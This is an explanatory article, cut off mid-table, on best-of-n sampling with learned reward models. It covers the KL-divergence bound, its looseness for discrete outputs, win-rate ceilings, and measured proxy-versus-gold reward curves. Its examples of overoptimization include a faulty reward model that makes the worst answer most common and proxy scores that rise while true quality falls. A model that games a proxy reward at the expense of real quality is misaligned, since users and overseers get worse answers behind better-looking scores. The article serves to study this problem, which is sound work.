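# Best-of-n sampling against learned reward models and its bounded divergence from the base policy

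## What best-of-n does and how distance from the base policy is measured

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. For each prompt, the operator draws n responses from the model, scores each one with a second neural network called the reward model, and returns the response with the highest score. Some engineers call this reranking or rejection sampling. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it requires generating and scoring n responses for each prompt instead of generating just one.

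However inaccurate the reward model is, the KL divergence of the returned answers' distribution from the base model's is at most log n − (n−1)/n. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This limit is relevant to safety, but how much protection it gives is less clear than it may seem.

### Language models and reward models

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) treats a model as a map from prompts to probability distributions over complete responses, which is enough for the theory of best-of-n. The distribution that supplies the n samples is called the base policy, or the reference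 policy in many papers. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing outputs. The base policy is typically a model that has already had some fine-tuning on human-written examples.

For the reward model, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give a recipe that is still a good introduction. They paid people to read posts from the website Reddit, look at two summaries of the same post and pick the better one, and they released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Their reward model started as a copy of a summarization model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. Training then lowered the loss

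$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $y_w$ is the summary that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Under this loss the difference between two scores comes to stand for the log odds that a person prefers the first summary to the second. A difference of 0 predicts a coin flip, a difference of 1 predicts a 73% preference, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

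The resulting score estimates human opinion, which is itself noisy. Labelers in this project agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The network also learned a bias towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, whereas human evaluators chose it about three quarters of the time. This bias does little harm when the model only grades summaries, but it matters more when its scores determine which summary a user sees.

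### The procedure, and one run by hand

For a prompt x and a chosen number n, best-of-n works as follows.

1. Draw n responses independently from the base policy.
2. Compute the reward model's score for each.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the others.

The third step uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves that order, such as doubling every score, doesn't change the result. Stiennon and colleagues consider this one of the method's advantages.

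Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with base-policy probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the reward model ranks A worst and C best. With n = 2, best-of-n returns A only when both draws are A, which happens with probability 0.3² = 0.09. It returns A or B when neither draw is C, which happens with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so it returns B with probability 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72. It returns C with the remaining probability, 0.19.

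Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the general version of this calculation for a finite set of responses with no tied scores. Write F(y) for the probability that a fresh base-policy response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then best-of-n returns y with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y\mid x)^n-F^-(y\mid x)^n .$$

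As n grows, the probability of the middle-ranked response, B, rises and then falls. It increases from 0.6 under the base policy to 0.72 at n = 2, even though the reward model scores C higher. At n = 10, B has fallen to about 0.35 and C has risen to about 0.65. As n grows further, C's probability approaches 1. A response that the base policy never produces would have probability zero at every n.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and Goodhart's law

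The ranking in this example came from the reward model, which can be wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the proxy reward, the computable score used for selection, from the true or gold reward, the actual quality of the response. If the reward model had ranked A and C the wrong way round, best-of-2 would return A with probability 0.51, B with 0.48 and C with 0.01. The operator would see the average proxy reward rise, as it always does under this method, while A, the worst answer, went from 30% of the output to 51%.

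Nobody observes the gold reward in ordinary use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes this limit in its model, where the proxy can be calibrated only with a finite number of pairwise comparisons. Experimenters therefore need a stand-in for the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. Yu and colleagues used reasoning problems with known answers, so the gold reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Using a reward model as the gold standard makes measurement inexpensive, but that model is itself a network trained on human preferences. Known answers provide a firmer standard but limit experiments to tasks with checkable answers.

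The general worry about proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the original, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For best-of-n, the regularity is the agreement between reward-model scores and real quality. To the extent that this agreement holds, it holds on responses like those in the reward model's training data. Selecting by score favours unusual responses, whose high scores may reflect a quirk of the network. Gao and colleagues call it overoptimization when further pursuit of the proxy harms the true objective.

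### Density ratio and KL divergence

To say how far selection has moved a policy, one can start with a single response. Its density ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. A ratio of 1.9 means that users now see the response 1.9 times as often as before. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, with the average taken under the new policy:

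$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the two policies generally changes its value, so it is a distance only in a loose sense. For the worked example, with the correct ranking and n = 2, the calculation runs:

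| Response | Base policy | Best-of-2 | Density ratio | Log of ratio | Share of the KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.3 | −1.204 | −0.108 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.131 |
| C (best) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.642 | 0.122 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.145 |

A post by OpenAI on the mathematics of Goodhart's law relates KL divergence to filtering. If someone samples from the base policy until a response falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the base policy is minus the natural logarithm of the set's probability under the base policy. For a set with 1% probability, the divergence is 4.6 nats. The 0.145 nats in the table correspond to a very mild filter that discards about 13% of the base policy's output.

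KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare response becomes much more likely. For example, a policy could make one harmful response 1,000 times more likely, raising its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and scale everything else down slightly to compensate. Its KL divergence from the base policy would be about 0.006 nats, far less than in the harmless example above, even though the density ratio for the harmful response is 1,000. A limit on KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that every density ratio stays small.

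KL also doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement. If A and C are swapped in the ranking, best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.140 nats, almost exactly the same as with the correct ranking.

### Why practitioners treat KL as a budget

KL does not measure quality, but people who train language models watch it closely, partly because of the reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarization policy by reinforcement learning, they subtracted from each summary's score a penalty proportional to the log of its density ratio. They wanted to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. Beirami and colleagues add that a policy close to the base policy largely keeps the base policy's other abilities, which the reward model may not measure.

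Averaged over responses, that penalty is the KL divergence, and the objective of KL-penalised reinforcement learning is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}),$$

where the positive number β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. A high β keeps the policy near home. One can also fix the amount in advance, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* does, and seek the highest proxy reward subject to a "divergence budget" K. The paper then asks how large K should be for a given number of human comparisons, which is a sensible thing to ask if scores become less trustworthy with distance. Gao and colleagues speak in the same spirit of KL as a resource that an optimizer spends. In best-of-n the operator controls the spending through n, and there is no β to tune.

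KL is a crude budget. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting proxy or gold reward, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Within a single method, however, they found regular relations between KL and reward, which is a large part of why the measure is still used.

### Where the method came from and who uses it now

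Papers on best-of-n commonly cite Stiennon and colleagues as an early source, though the method had a supporting role in that work. They trained their main policies with reinforcement learning, which took roughly 320 GPU-days for the larger model. They used best-of-n to test scoring rules, picking the top scorer among up to 2,048 summaries and asking people to judge its quality. Their learned reward models did much better on this test than ROUGE, an automatic metric that compares a summary's wording with a human-written reference. They also sent winners from best-of-8 up to best-of-512 back to the labelers and trained later reward models on the resulting comparisons.

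Best-of-n soon proved competitive with training. In WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions with a web browser, the best-of-64 version beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, and best-of-4 already gave a significant gain in human preference. OpenAI suggests that best-of-64 may have won partly because its 64 attempts visited many more websites, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of the selection step.

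In 2025 and 2026, the simplest use of best-of-n is still to choose answers at inference time, while the system is responding to a user. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as widely used for this purpose, and Lambert reports that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query. Additional computation helps less as n rises, so *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats the choice of n as a trade-off between expected reward and the resources used for generation. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra samples help only if the candidates differ enough from one another and the selector is reliable. Instead of a learned reward model, some systems select answers using the language model's own confidence or a knockout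 tournament of pairwise judgements.

The other use is to produce training targets. The developer runs best-of-n over a large set of prompts, keeps the winning responses, and fine-tunes the model on them, so the repeated sampling happens during training and each user's query needs only one draw. Lambert calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. It is now used well beyond chat. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world, the developers drew four reasoning traces per query, kept those that passed a correctness check and two further filters, and ended with about a million training examples. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) selects among a teacher model's written rationales by how much each one helps a frozen scoring model predict the right item. However,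 fine-tuning creates a new policy, and the KL limit on the best-of-n sampler does not automatically apply to it.

At inference time, the reward model only selects among responses sampled from the base policy, so best-of-n can't return a response the base policy never produces. Yet in the three-response example, one swapped ranking was enough to make the worst response the most common one, at a divergence of 0.14 nats from the base policy. Does reranking only the base policy's own samples limit the damage a faulty reward model can do?

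## The bound on the KL divergence and when it is loose

Reranking limits how far a faulty reward model can move the output distribution, at least on average, and the limit depends only on n. The proof replaces each response's score with its rank among the base policy's responses, after which the calculation no longer depends on the reward model.

### From scores to percentiles

For a single prompt, we assume for now that the base policy's responses are so varied that no two draws have the same score. Each response's percentile u is the probability that a fresh base-policy response scores lower, so a response at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of base-policy responses. The percentile of a random base-policy response is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a tenth of the draws land in the bottom tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on. This is true of any reward model, whatever scale its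 scores use.

Best-of-n then amounts to drawing n numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeping the largest. The largest is below t only if all n numbers are below t, which has probability tⁿ. Differentiating tⁿ gives the density of the winner's percentile:

$$n\,u^{\,n-1},\qquad 0<u\le 1 .$$

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses this density in its simplest example, where the outputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

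Under the base policy the percentile has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the density ratio of a response at percentile u, and it never exceeds n. With n = 4, a median response has a ratio of 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so users see such responses half as often as before. Responses near the very top appear almost four times as often. Averaging the log of this ratio over the winner's percentile gives the KL divergence:

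$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du .$$

The function uⁿ log u − uⁿ/n has derivative n·u^(n−1) log u. It equals −1/n at u = 1 and tends to 0 as u goes to 0, so the last integral is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\big)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The reward model decides which responses sit at which percentile, but the integral depends only on the percentiles. The value is therefore the same for a perfect reward model, one that assigns every response an arbitrary fixed number, and one that ranks responses in reverse order of quality. A useless reward model moves the policy less if it produces a fresh random number each time it scores a response, because the winner is then an ordinary draw from the base policy and the divergence is zero. A bad reward model never pushes the divergence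 above the formula's value.

### What a nat costs

The table gives the formula's value for several values of n. The last column shows the fraction of the base policy's output that a simple filter with the same KL would keep.

| Samples n | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats | Share of output kept by a filter at the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.2% |
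| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.0045% |

Best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a KL divergence of log n. OpenAI describes that estimate as roughly correct, but the true value is nearly one nat lower for large n because best-of-n is less strict than such a cut. With 64 draws, there is a 36% chance that none lands in the top 1/64, in which case best-of-n returns a sample from below that cutoff.

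For large n, the formula is close to log n − 1, so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times (a factor of e) as many samples. The factor is larger at small n. For example, adding one nat to the value at n = 2 requires about 8 samples, a fourfold increase. Going from 10 nats to 11 would mean raising n from 60,000 to about 163,000 for every prompt. OpenAI regards this slow growth as the method's main limitation, since its reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization had typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

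The bound grows slowly with n, which is reassuring if the reward model may be faulty. Mistakenly setting n to 1,000 instead of 100 raises the bound by only 2.3 nats. The bound also makes a KL budget easy to enforce. Balasundaram and Rameshwar meet a budget of K nats by setting n = e^K, which relies on the looser bound of log n. For a budget of 3 nats, this gives 20 samples, while the full formula allows 53.

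The ceiling holds for each prompt separately, and so it also holds for the average over any mix of prompts.

### Why papers treated the formula as exact

For several years, researchers quoted log n − (n−1)/n as the KL divergence of best-of-n without qualification. Beirami and colleagues list six works from 2020 to 2024 that did so, including the summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues and the overoptimization study by Gao and colleagues. The derivation above is correct as long as draws never tie. OpenAI's 2022 post gave the right condition, calling the formula exact for distributions without point masses (single outcomes with positive probability).

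A language model's output distribution is discrete. Each response is a finite string of tokens with positive probability, so the same string can appear more than once among n draws. A duplicate adds no new candidate, so selection has less effect than the formula implies.

In a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, Beirami and colleagues proved that for language models the formula is an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be far below it. They add that the earlier derivation didn't state how improbable individual responses must be, for a given n, for the formula to be a good approximation. Papers that plotted reward against the formula overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the base policy, so the correction makes the method look better.

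### The exact divergence for discrete responses

For discrete responses, each response now occupies an interval of the percentile line whose length is its base-policy probability. In the earlier example with three responses, A covers 0 to 0.3, B covers 0.3 to 0.9 and C covers 0.9 to 1. Best-of-n returns a response when the largest of n uniform draws lands in its interval. For an interval from a to b, this happens with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, which is the exact formula from the previous section in different letters.

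Dividing by the base-policy probability b − a gives the response's density ratio, and this ratio turns out to be the average height of the curve n·u^(n−1) over the stretch. The smooth curve has become a staircase. The function t log t is convex, so replacing a varying quantity with its average can only reduce the average of t log t. For every response, then,

$$(b^n-a^n)\log\frac{b^n-a^n}{b-a}\;\le\;\int_a^b n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du .$$

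Summing both sides over all responses gives the true KL divergence on the left and the integral over the whole line, log n − (n−1)/n, on the right. This completes the proof by Beirami and colleagues, who assume a finite set of responses with distinct scores.

In the three-response example at n = 2, the true divergence is 0.145 nats and the ceiling is 0.193. B accounts for 0.031 of the 0.048-nat gap, A for 0.017 and C for about 0.0001. Wide stretches contribute the most to the gap because the curve changes a lot between their ends, while a narrow stretch such as C's contributes almost nothing. The ceiling depends on n alone, but swapping A and C in the ranking changed the divergence slightly because it put the staircase's steps in a different order.

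Beirami and colleagues give an even simpler case in which the formula fails badly. A model has two equally likely outputs, 0 and 1, and the reward model prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The exact divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log 2-h\!\left(2^{-n}\right),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

At n = 4, the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. By n = 16, the true value is almost at its limit of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the divergence of a policy that always answers 1 from a fair coin. The formula keeps rising with n, giving 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 3.17 at n = 64.

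### How large the gap can be

Repeated draws cause the gap between the formula and the true divergence, so its size should depend on how often draws repeat. The chance that two independent draws are identical is the sum of the squared base-policy probabilities of all responses. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n−1) times this sum. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, this limit is four times the expected number of identical pairs among them.

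If no response has a base-policy probability above δ, the sum of squares is also at most δ, and the result takes a simpler form:

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;2n(n-1)\,\delta .$$

At n = 64, the multiplier is 8,064, so guaranteeing that the formula is accurate to 0.01 nats requires the most probable response to have a probability of roughly one in a million or less. Long answers usually meet this condition easily. Suppose the most probable response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a 90% chance, which would be unusually predictable text. The whole response then has a probability of about 0.00003, and the gap is at most 0.21 nats. With 300 such tokens, the gap is negligible. However, the bound on the gap grows roughly with the square of n. At n = 1,000 and δ of one in a million, it allows a gap of 2 nats when the formula gives 5.91, although the actual gap may be much smaller.

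A lower limit on the gap between the formula and the true divergence depends on ε, the base policy's probability of giving the highest-scoring response, which need not be the most probable one. As n grows, best-of-n returns this response almost every time, and a policy that always returns it has a KL divergence of log(1/ε). The true divergence never exceeds log(1/ε) at any n, but the formula keeps growing like log n − 1, so the gap approaches log(nε) − 1. Beirami and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap that grows in the same way, without limit once nε is large. For example, if the highest-scoring response has a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence at n = 60,000 is at most 6.9 nats, whereas the formula gives 10.

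Before n reaches 1/ε, the true divergence can rise unevenly as n grows. Beirami and colleagues plotted a constructed case with five responses, where the top scorer has probability 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence soon levels off at about 1.4 nats, because the sampler keeps returning the best of the four common responses. It climbs again at around n = 10,000, when there are enough samples to turn up the rare top scorer. In a second case, with 200 responses, the top three have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1, and the divergence flattens and then rises again near n = 1,000 and near n = 100,000. The formula gives a smooth curve in both cases and misses the plateaus.

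Researchers disagree mildly about how much of this carries over to real language models. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, treat the responses as continuous and give the formula as an equality. They argue in a footnote that there are so many possible responses, each with such low probability, that they expect the true divergence to be only slightly below the bound. This seems right for essays, summaries and most chat replies at moderate n, but it is wrong for a question with one short correct answer, where a model is likely to repeat itself within a few draws.

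### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the exact divergence means summing over every possible response, which nobody can do for a real model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only one easily obtained number, the base-policy probability of the response that best-of-n returned. The derivation cuts the percentile line at 1 − ε, where ε is again the probability of the top-scoring response. Above the cut it uses that response's exact contribution to the divergence, and below the cut it keeps the smooth integral, which can only overstate the contribution of the others. The sum of the two parts is

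$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big[\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big]+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

This expression is almost exactly log n − (n−1)/n when nε is tiny, and close to log(1/ε), the level at which the true divergence settles, when nε is large. With the correct ε, it is a proven upper bound and is tighter than log n − (n−1)/n.

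Operators rarely know which possible response would score highest, so they don't know ε. The estimator therefore uses the probability of the response actually returned and averages the result over repeated runs. For the fair coin, this substitution introduces no error, because both outputs have probability one half. At n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, between the true value of 0.46 and the formula's 0.64.

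Beirami and colleagues prove that every estimate lies between zero and the formula. They conjecture that the average estimate is never below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical trials support this. The estimate can be noisy when a rare high-scoring response appears in some runs but not in others. It also requires the base policy's probabilities, which best-of-n sampling does not need.

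They tested the estimator on Gemma 2, a Google language model, in its version with 9 billion parameters fine-tuned to follow instructions. The four prompts came from the Alpaca dataset of instructions:

- turn a sentence about tomorrow's rain into a yes/no question;
- describe the function of a computer motherboard;
- name the capital of France;
- give three tips for staying healthy.

In one run the reward was the response's log-probability under the model itself, and in another it was the negative of the response's length, which favored shorter ones. On two of the prompts, including the one about France, the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20, while the estimator stayed close to the tighter upper bound. The researchers had to approximate that bound too, estimating ε from 100 samples. They also tested prompts that asked for German and French translations of either a five-word sentence about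 buying bread or the full abstract of their own paper.

These tests show that the gap occurs in a real model, but they provide little evidence about how common it is. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the prompts by hand. The first reward, the model's own log-probability, also favours a large gap because the highest-scoring response is the most probable one, which makes ε as large as it can be for that model. A learned reward model may well give its highest score to a response that the base policy rarely generates, in which case the formula remains accurate up to a larger n.

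### Tied scores and continuous outputs

The proof for discrete responses does not cover generators with continuous outputs, such as diffusion models for images, or scorers that give many different responses the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to both cases.

1. Draw n independent waiting times from the exponential distribution with mean 1. A classical result by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi implies that any set of n independent scores, once sorted, has the same distribution as these sorted waiting times after a single non-decreasing function T has been applied to all of them.
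2. A base-policy score therefore behaves like T applied to one waiting time, and the winning score behaves like the same T applied to the longest of n.
3. Given a score, pick a response at random from those that have it. This step is also the same for the base policy and for best-of-n.
4. Passing two random quantities through the same step can never increase the KL divergence between them. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. The divergence between the two policies is therefore no larger than the divergence between the longest of n waiting times and a single one.
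5. The substitution u = 1 − e^(−x) turns that last divergence into the percentile integral, whose value is log n − (n−1)/n.

The third step requires best-of-n to break ties without favouring any of the tied responses, for instance by tossing a coin. If the system instead prefers the shorter of two tied responses, one can count that preference as part of the score, and the bound still holds. Mroueh also shows when the formula is exact. Every response must have its own score, and the distribution of scores must be continuous and strictly increasing, which requires infinitely many possible outputs. Later work has adopted the corrected reading. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), for example, lists the expression as an upper bound and credits both proofs.

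Ties can make the bound loose even when every response is extremely rare. Suppose a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, and the base policy is right half the time. Each complete solution may have a probability of less than one in a trillion, but best-of-n only shifts probability from the wrong answers as a group to the correct ones. The divergence is therefore the same as for the fair coin and never exceeds 0.69 nats. The guarantee of 2n(n−1)δ fails here because it requires distinct scores. Learned reward models seldom have this problem because their scores are finely graded.

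Mroueh's argument works for other measures of distance too, and two of them put the small KL figures in perspective. Total variation distance is the largest change in probability that any set of responses undergoes. For best-of-n its ceiling is

$$\left(\tfrac1n\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}-\left(\tfrac1n\right)^{\frac{n}{n-1}},$$

which is 0.25 at n = 2 and 0.92 at n = 64. So at n = 64, with only 3.17 nats of KL divergence, there can be a set of responses whose share of the output rises by 92 percentage points. The second measure is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, which averages the log ratio under the base policy. Its ceiling is n − 1 − log n, or 58.8 nats at n = 64. Best-of-n all but eliminates the lowest-ranked responses, and the swapped divergence puts heavy weight on that loss. The usual direction gives it almost none.

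### Selecting block by block

Everything so far concerns one selection among complete responses. In blockwise best-of-n, the system samples n continuations of a fixed number of tokens, appends the one with the highest score to the text and repeats. According to Beirami and colleagues, the blockwise method generally achieves a similar balance of reward and KL divergence to single selection with n one tenth as large. They prove that its KL divergence is at most the single-selection formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks.

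A 300-token answer in blocks of 30 tokens involves ten selections. With n = 4, each selection adds at most 0.64 nats, so the bound is about 6.4 nats, the same as for choosing among roughly 1,600 complete responses. The expected number of blocks also depends on the new policy, so a reward model that scores long answers higher can raise the bound by making the answers longer. Unlike the original bound, the blockwise bound is therefore not fixed by n alone unless the operator also caps the length.

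### The ceiling on win rate

The percentile argument also limits how often best-of-n can beat the base policy. The win rate is the probability that a policy's response scores higher than a fresh base-policy response, with ties counting half. Imagine n + 1 independent draws from the base policy, of which n go to best-of-n and one goes to its opponent. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to be the highest of all, so the opponent holds the highest with probability 1/(n+1), and best-of-n wins the rest of the time:

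$$\text{win rate}=\int_0^1 u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The win rate of best-of-n against the base policy, n/(n + 1), is two thirds at n = 2, 80% at n = 4, 94% at n = 16 and 98.5% at n = 64. Gui and colleagues give this formula as exact under their assumption that responses are continuous. Beirami and colleagues prove that for discrete responses it is again an upper bound, because best-of-n and the base policy sometimes produce the same response and tie. For the fair coin, the win rate is 72% at n = 4 and cannot exceed 75% for any n, because even a policy that always returns 1 ties with the base policy half the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

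Unlike the gap for KL divergence, the gap here can't grow without limit, because it approaches ε/2 as n increases. It is at most (n−1)δ/2 when no response has a probability above δ. With n = 1,000 and δ of one in a million, n/(n+1) is therefore accurate to within 0.0005, while the corresponding guarantee for the KL formula only limits its error to 2 nats.

These win rates are computed with the same reward model that selected the responses. If it ranks responses in the reverse order of their true quality, best-of-64 still wins 98.5% of comparisons by proxy reward but only 1.5% by gold reward. The KL divergence from the base policy is still 3.17 nats.

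## Measured curves of proxy reward against gold reward

An operator can't tell from the KL bound whether 64 samples will give better answers than 4. That depends on how good the reward model's top choices are, which researchers have to measure. They plot the average gold and proxy rewards of the selected response against n.

### A large reward model in place of human judges

Each point on these curves takes many human labels because quality changes little from one value of n to the next, and comparing reward models of different sizes takes many curves. In 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences collected for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model.

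1. A base policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, answered prompts drawn from a broad range of written instructions.
2. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the one with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000.
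4. They ran best-of-n with each proxy as the selector and recorded the winner's gold score.

All of these networks belonged to the GPT-3 family. The researchers shifted the scores so that the base policy averages zero and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the base policy's average.

In one example from the experiment, best-of-n used a 12-million-parameter proxy to select an answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score rose throughout, while the gold score fell and then rose. Single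 prompts are often this erratic, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

### One pool of samples for every n

The WebGPT project introduced an efficient way to estimate the gold reward of best-of-n. It draws one pool of N responses per prompt and averages the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of n responses from the pool. The same pool can be used for every n up to N. The simpler method for best-of-1,000 is to draw 1,000 responses, record the gold reward of the winner and repeat, but each run then yields only one number and its responses aren't reused for other values of n. OpenAI explains the WebGPT estimator in its post on Goodhart's law, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives it in full.

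Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward, so that rank 1 is the worst and rank N the best. The response at rank i wins a subset exactly when the subset contains it and takes its other n − 1 members from the i − 1 responses ranked below. Counting those subsets gives each response its weight:

$$\hat R_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\;g_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the gold reward of the response at rank i. Suppose a pool has four responses whose gold rewards, from lowest to highest proxy score, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. For n = 2 there are six subsets. The lowest-ranked response wins none of them, and the others win one, two and three. The estimate is (0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4)/6 = 0.58. The same four numbers give 0.50 for n = 1, 0.53 for n = 3 and 0.40 for n = 4, so a single small pool already yields a curve that rises and falls.

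The estimator is unbiased because any n members of a pool of independent draws are themselves n independent draws. It is less precise as n approaches N. The pool has only one subset of size N, so the last point for each prompt comes from a single response. Neighbouring points also share most of their data, which makes the curve look more precise than it is. The pool gives no information about n larger than N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a curve which rises all the way to n = N can still fall at larger n, because a fault confined to the top fraction δ of responses has little effect until n is near 1/δ.

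Every response in the pool needs a gold label, and *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this standard practice. According to the paper, the labelling work is proportional to the number of prompts times N, after which researchers can test any number of reward models on the same pool without further labelling. For 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, this takes just over a million labels, which a gold network can supply but a team of human labelers realistically can't.

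The gold label must also be independent of the score used for selection. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) points out that the maximum of a noisy judge's scores tends to rise with n even if every candidate is equally good. If all K of the judge's scores for each candidate are used to choose the winner, no calculation on those scores can, in general, give an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality. At least one score per candidate has to be kept out of the selection, or the winner has to be scored again afterward.

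### A parabola in the square root of KL

From curves made in this way, Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for the average gold reward under best-of-n:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})} .$$

Using d, the square root of the KL divergence, makes sense for mild selection because the average reward then changes in proportion to the strength of the selection, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that strength. Reward therefore rises in proportion to d at first. The coefficient α is the slope of this initial rise, and β sets how fast the curve bends down. Each reward model has its own α and β.

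The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The KL divergence at the peak is α²/(4β²). Gold reward is back at the base policy's level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. (One figure caption in the original paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

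The table works through an example with α = 1 and β = 0.25. These are round numbers for illustration, not measured coefficients.

| Samples n | KL in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
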